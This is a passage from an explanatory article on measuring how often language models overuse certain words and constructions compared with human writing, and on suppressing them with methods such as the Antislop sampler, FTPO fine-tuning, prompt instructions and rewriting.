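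The lack of complaints suggests that the habit is at least less conspicuous than it was in GPT-5.5. It doesn't prove that the habit is gone, since OpenAI discovered the size of the first increase only by counting words. Researchers could send the same few thousand everyday questions to GPT-6 and to any older models still available, and count the mentions of creatures unrelated to the question. Repeating the test with the published part of the Nerdy prompt would also show whether a playful instruction still makes the models mention goblins.

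## Measuring and suppressing overused phrases

OpenAI tracked "goblin" by comparing its models with one another. Such counts can show that a habit is growing, but only a comparison with human writing can show that a model uses a word too often. Researchers usually divide the word's frequency in the model's text by its frequency in human text:

overuse ratio = frequency in model text / frequency in human text

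Paech, Roush and colleagues (2025), in *Antislop*, had each model answer 2,000 creative-writing prompts from Reddit. They calculated the ratio of a word's frequency in the model's text to its frequency in human text, and did the same for sequences of two or three words, leaving out function words such as "the". A ratio of 1 means that the model uses the word or sequence as often as people do. In gemma-3-12b's text, "heart hammered ribs" was 1,192 times as frequent as in human text, and "Elara" 85,513 times.

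These two ratios have different baselines. The human rate for "heart hammered ribs" comes from Reddit stories and out-of-copyright books. The human rate for "Elara" comes from word counts for general text, where characters' names are rarer than in fiction, so part of its ratio comes from comparing fiction with other writing.

### How the baseline changes the result

In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) studied sentences that reject one description to offer a grander one, such as "We do not sell products. We build experiences." Epanorthosis is the classical name for correcting oneself for effect. Three Claude models of different sizes wrote short English texts in several genres, from prompts that never mentioned this figure of speech. A program then counted "not X but Y" and similar patterns per 10,000 words.

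| Genre | Human rate | Claude's rate | Ratio within the genre | Ratio of Claude's speeches to this human rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encyclopedia articles | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.2 | 27.9 |
| Journalism | 2.4 | 2.0 | 0.9 | 14.0 |
| Academic abstracts | 3.6 | 7.8 | 2.2 | 9.3 |
| Fiction | 7.5 | 4.1 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
| Informal questions and answers | 8.2 | 1.3 | 0.2 | 4.1 |
| Speeches | 14.9 | 33.5 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
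| Argumentative essays | 17.2 | 22.0 | 1.3 | 1.9 |

Claude used the rhetorical figure 33.5 times per 10,000 words in speeches, and human speakers used it 14.9 times, a ratio of 2.2. Comparing Claude's speeches with encyclopedia articles instead would give a ratio of 27.9.

Claude overused the figure in speeches and underused it in informal answers, where people often correct themselves. An average over all genres would hide these differences. The evidence for them is weak. Only these two differences reach the usual 5% threshold, and with seven genres, the chance that at least one would do so by luck is 30%. Boggia notes that neither result would remain significant after a strict correction for testing several genres. The excess in speeches also came from the two larger models, while the smallest matched the human rate.

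The date of the human text also matters. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-6-sol the titles and abstracts of real papers on language technology, had it write the rest, and then counted how often "rather than" appeared per 1,000 words.

| Source of titles and abstracts | Original papers | GPT-6-sol's papers | Ratio |
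|---|---|---|---|
| 200 papers from 2019 | 0.11 | 1.98 | 18 |
| 200 papers from 2026 | 1.06 | 2.24 | 2.1 |

The model's rate is nearly the same in both rows, but the baseline is almost ten times as high in the second, probably because many authors now write with the help of models. Older text avoids this problem, but usage may have changed since it was written. Boggia's human speeches are by Lincoln, Jefferson and others of their eras, and if modern speakers use the figure less, Claude uses it more than twice as often as they do.

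The way human text is averaged can change how overused a phrase appears. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *Not X, but When*, counted the Mandarin equivalent of "not X, but Y" in answers from five commercial models. Their human baseline, which gives four kinds of text equal weight, is 0.942 uses per 10,000 characters, so the models' rates are 2.5 to 9.2 times the human rate. Pooling all eight kinds of human text would lower the baseline to 0.664 and raise the ratios to between 3.6 and 13.1, although both baselines are based on the same 38 human uses.

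Finally, the counting program makes mistakes. Boggia and a second annotator checked an Italian version on 206 passages and found that 82% of its hits in model text were actual corrections, but only 17% in human text, where "not" and "but" usually mark an ordinary contrast. If the English version makes the same errors, it inflates the human rate more than Claude's. Adjusting for this would raise Claude's ratio from 2.2 to about 11 for speeches and from 0.2 to about 0.8 for informal answers, where most of the apparent underuse would disappear. This adjustment ignores the corrections that the program misses.

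### How Antislop suppresses a phrase

Antislop uses the overuse ratio to compile a list of patterns for each model and then suppresses them, either while the model writes or through training. Many of these patterns are common to most models. "Flickered" was one of the 120 most overused words for 66 of 67 models.

The simplest way to suppress a word is to lower the score of its first token so far that the program never picks it. This also blocks every other word that starts with the same token. If the tokenizer splits "catatonic" into "cat" and "atonic", a ban on "catatonic" removes all the words that begin with the token "cat". The Antislop sampler instead waits until a whole pattern has appeared:

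1. The model writes as usual, while the program stores the most likely candidates at each step.
2. When a listed pattern appears, the program goes back to the pattern's first token.
3. It multiplies that token's probability by 10^(−10*s*), where *s* is the strength of the ban, from 0 to 1.
4. It drops candidates that are far less likely than the top one and picks again.

Suppose a user asks for an essay on weaving and "tapestry" is on the list. The model gives "tapestry" a probability of 99% and the next candidate, "mural", 0.05%. At a strength of 0.2, the sampler divides the probability of "tapestry" by 100, to 0.99%. "Mural" is still only a twentieth as likely, below the cut-off of a tenth in this example, so the sampler keeps "tapestry". At a strength of 0.4, the sampler removed about 90% of listed patterns in ordinary writing but allowed them when the prompt required them.

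Each correction also provides a training example. If the model has written "Once upon a time, Princess" and continues with "Elara", the program records "Elara" as the rejected token and names such as "Nadia" and "Freya" as acceptable ones. Paech and colleagues train the model on these examples with a method they call final token preference optimization (FTPO). For each acceptable token, let Δ be its score minus the rejected token's score. The main part of the training penalty is

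w · ln(1 + exp(m − Δ)), where w = (m − Δ)/m, limited to between 0 and 1

The margin *m* is normally 2. If "Elara" has a score of 5 and "Nadia" 4, Δ is −1, w is 1 and the penalty is about 3.05. Once "Nadia" leads by 2, w is 0 and this part of the training stops. When Paech and colleagues effectively switched off this stopping rule, the model's writing degenerated into repetitions of single words. Further penalties keep the scores of unlisted tokens close to their original values and let those of listed tokens move more freely.

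They compared FTPO with direct preference optimization (DPO), the standard method for training on pairs of answers, using the same examples for both. GPT-5 scored the writing out of 100.

| Version of gemma-3-12b | Patterns on the list | Reduction in listed patterns | Writing quality | Variety of vocabulary (original = 100) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | | | 67.8 | 100 |
| FTPO | 2,000 | 92% | 68.9 | 101 |
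| FTPO | 8,000 | 83% | 67.5 | 95 |
| DPO | 2,000 | 82% | 63.0 | 91 |
| DPO | 8,000 | 81% | 54.6 | 74 |

The sampler removed every listed pattern and scored slightly above the original model, whereas blocking the first tokens of 8,000 patterns cut the quality score to 28. FTPO did less well on Llama-3.3-70B, where the reduction was 66%. That model tended to become repetitive, so Paech and colleagues trained only its output table.

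No human readers judged the results. The scoring instructions focus on faults such as bad grammar, incoherence and repetition within one text, so the scores are good evidence that FTPO did little damage. They are weaker evidence of whether people who read many of the model's stories would find them more varied.

### Comparing the remedies

Boggia tested several other remedies on Italian texts. The table lists these remedies alongside Antislop's. The studies used different models, patterns and prompts, so small differences between the percentages mean little.

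| Remedy | Who can use it | Reduction | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One-line instruction in the prompt | Any user | 48% to 72%, depending on genre | A few extra tokens |
| Antislop's sampler | Anyone with access to token probabilities | 100% of listed patterns | 69% to 96% lower speed |
| Writing six answers and keeping the one with fewest uses | Anyone with a counting program | 65% | Six answers for each one used |
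| Having a model rewrite the answer | Any user | 100% | A second answer |
| Fine-tuning | Anyone with the weights | 66% to 98%, though one attempt increased use | Training, and possible damage to the model |

**Instructions in the prompt.** In *The Most Famous AI Writing Tic Is Also the Most Mysterious*, Oremus (2026) reports that an OpenAI product manager recommended custom instructions to users who dislike "It's not X; it's Y". An instruction takes little effort to add, but like the goblin ban in Codex, it leaves the habit in the model. Its effect is also hard to control. In Boggia's test, the average rates in speeches and essays fell close to those of older Italian texts. This average is misleading because the two larger Claude models stopped using the figure altogether, while the smallest only halved its use. Paech and colleagues warn that telling a model to avoid particular words can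 backfire.

**Changing token scores.** Banning first tokens doesn't work against "not X, but Y", because the pattern consists of ordinary tokens that the model uses constantly. Antislop can search for the whole sentence pattern, and this completely removed the construction in Qwen3-4B, a small model. But the program matches only the form of a sentence, so it also blocks corrections that a reader needs. Going back and choosing again also slows the model down. With 8,000 patterns, speed fell by 96%, so an answer took 25 times as long. Paech and colleagues call this a worst case, since few uses require such a long list.

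Rewriting a finished answer can remove constructions that no list of words would catch. One Reddit user quoted by Oremus suggested pasting Claude's text into another chatbot and telling it to act as a copy editor with a strict ban. A total ban is easy to apply, but a model may be poor at judging which uses to keep. Peng and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 to compare answers that contained an unneeded "not X, but Y" with versions that simply stated Y. The originals scored 0.63, where 0.5 is a tie, and the score was practically the same when the correction was needed.

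**Sampling several candidates.** Keeping the best of six answers works only if at least one avoids the habit. Another method, which restored some variety to models' stories, is to ask the model for several answers with a probability for each. A program then draws one at random, as *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains. A program has to do this because tuned models tend to give the same answer when asked to choose at random, even if they can describe the right probabilities, according to research cited in *Sample What You Say* (2026).

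The stated probabilities may add little to the effect of asking for a list. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) measured the share of possible answers to simple questions that a model gave when allowed up to 100. Asking for probabilities raised the share from 92.4% to 93.8% for a Llama model with 8 billion parameters but lowered it from 92.8% to 87.2% for GPT-4o. The method also works better against some habits than others. It can produce a heroine who isn't called Elara, but every candidate on the list may still contain "not X, but Y".

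**Retraining.** Fine-tuning adds no delay once it is finished, but the result depends on the method. Boggia first trained an adapter for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct with DPO on 570 pairs of emphatic and plain texts, and use of the figure rose from 60.3 to 68.9 per 10,000 words. Supervised fine-tuning on 797 plain texts cut it by about 98%. Boggia could weaken this adapter to allow some uses, but the effect varied by genre. At three-quarters strength, essays contained 12.3 uses per 10,000 words, close to the human rate of about 12, but speeches contained none. At one-quarter strength, promotional texts contained more uses than they did without the adapter. Each genre would therefore need its own setting. Boggia has not yet measured whether the adapter changes the meaning of what the model writes.

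Later training may also bring a habit back if it relies on reward models that favour the habit. Zamaraeva and colleagues gave four open reward models real sentences with a "rather than" clause and versions that replaced the clause with another of the same length. All four gave the originals higher scores on average.

### When another phrase takes its place

Measuring the reduction in listed patterns misses whatever replaces them. Antislop's software repeats its search after the first round of bans because new overused patterns appear once the old ones are gone.

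GPT-6-sol showed a similar shift without any ban. When it revised the papers it had written from 2019 abstracts, "rather than" fell from 1.98 to 1.84 uses per 1,000 words, but "X, not Y" rose from 1.23 to 1.77. Counting only "rather than" would have shown an improvement. Zamaraeva and colleagues found that the model seldom swapped one form for the other within a sentence, so "X, not Y" mostly appeared in new places.

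Something similar may have happened to the best-known signs of AI writing. *AI Tells* (Druck, 2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra uses em dashes 88% less often than people did before ChatGPT, but its rate of telling readers what things are not is 12 times as high as theirs. These figures show that a model can lose a famous habit and still have a strong one of the same general kind, though they don't show that one replaced the other.

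### Which phrases are worth removing?

Most uses of an overused phrase do no harm. Peng and colleagues sorted 307 uses of "not X, but Y" in models' answers by whether the context called for them. "The bottleneck is not the CPU, but disk I/O" is useful if the user has just said that a faster processor didn't help, but unneeded if nobody has mentioned the processor. They found that 45.9% of the models' uses were useful, 52.8% were correct but unneeded, and 1.3% were wrong or misleading. Among 33 human uses, 63.6% were useful. The exact shares for the models are uncertain because Claude assigned the labels, although the researchers audited them, but removing every use would remove many good ones.

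The case for removing a harmless phrase depends on how often a reader meets it. In a study by Zamaraeva and colleagues, two of the researchers labelled uses of "rather than" without knowing where each came from. In papers from 2026, 11.5% of the uses annoyed one of them and 8.3% annoyed the other, compared with 1.6% and none in papers from 2019. If each use independently has an 11.5% chance of annoying a reader, a typical 2026 paper, with six uses, has a 52% chance of doing so at least once (1 − 0.885⁶). The two researchers seldom objected to the same sentences, so no list of bad examples would satisfy both, but using the phrase less often probably would.

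Oremus points out that such habits help readers recognise AI writing, which is an argument for leaving them alone. But they are an unreliable sign. Two other members of Zamaraeva's team thought passages with "rather than" were more likely to be AI-written, yet neither did better than chance at telling GPT models' papers from 2019 human papers. People who have always written this way may therefore be suspected of using AI.

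A false term such as "vegetative electron microscopy" is worth removing even if it appears only once, and so is a gambling slogan in an answer to a customer. For an ordinary phrase, a high ratio is only a reason to look closer. Before reducing its use, developers would also need evidence that readers of that genre are tired of it or that many uses are unnecessary. They should aim for the human rate in that genre instead of zero.
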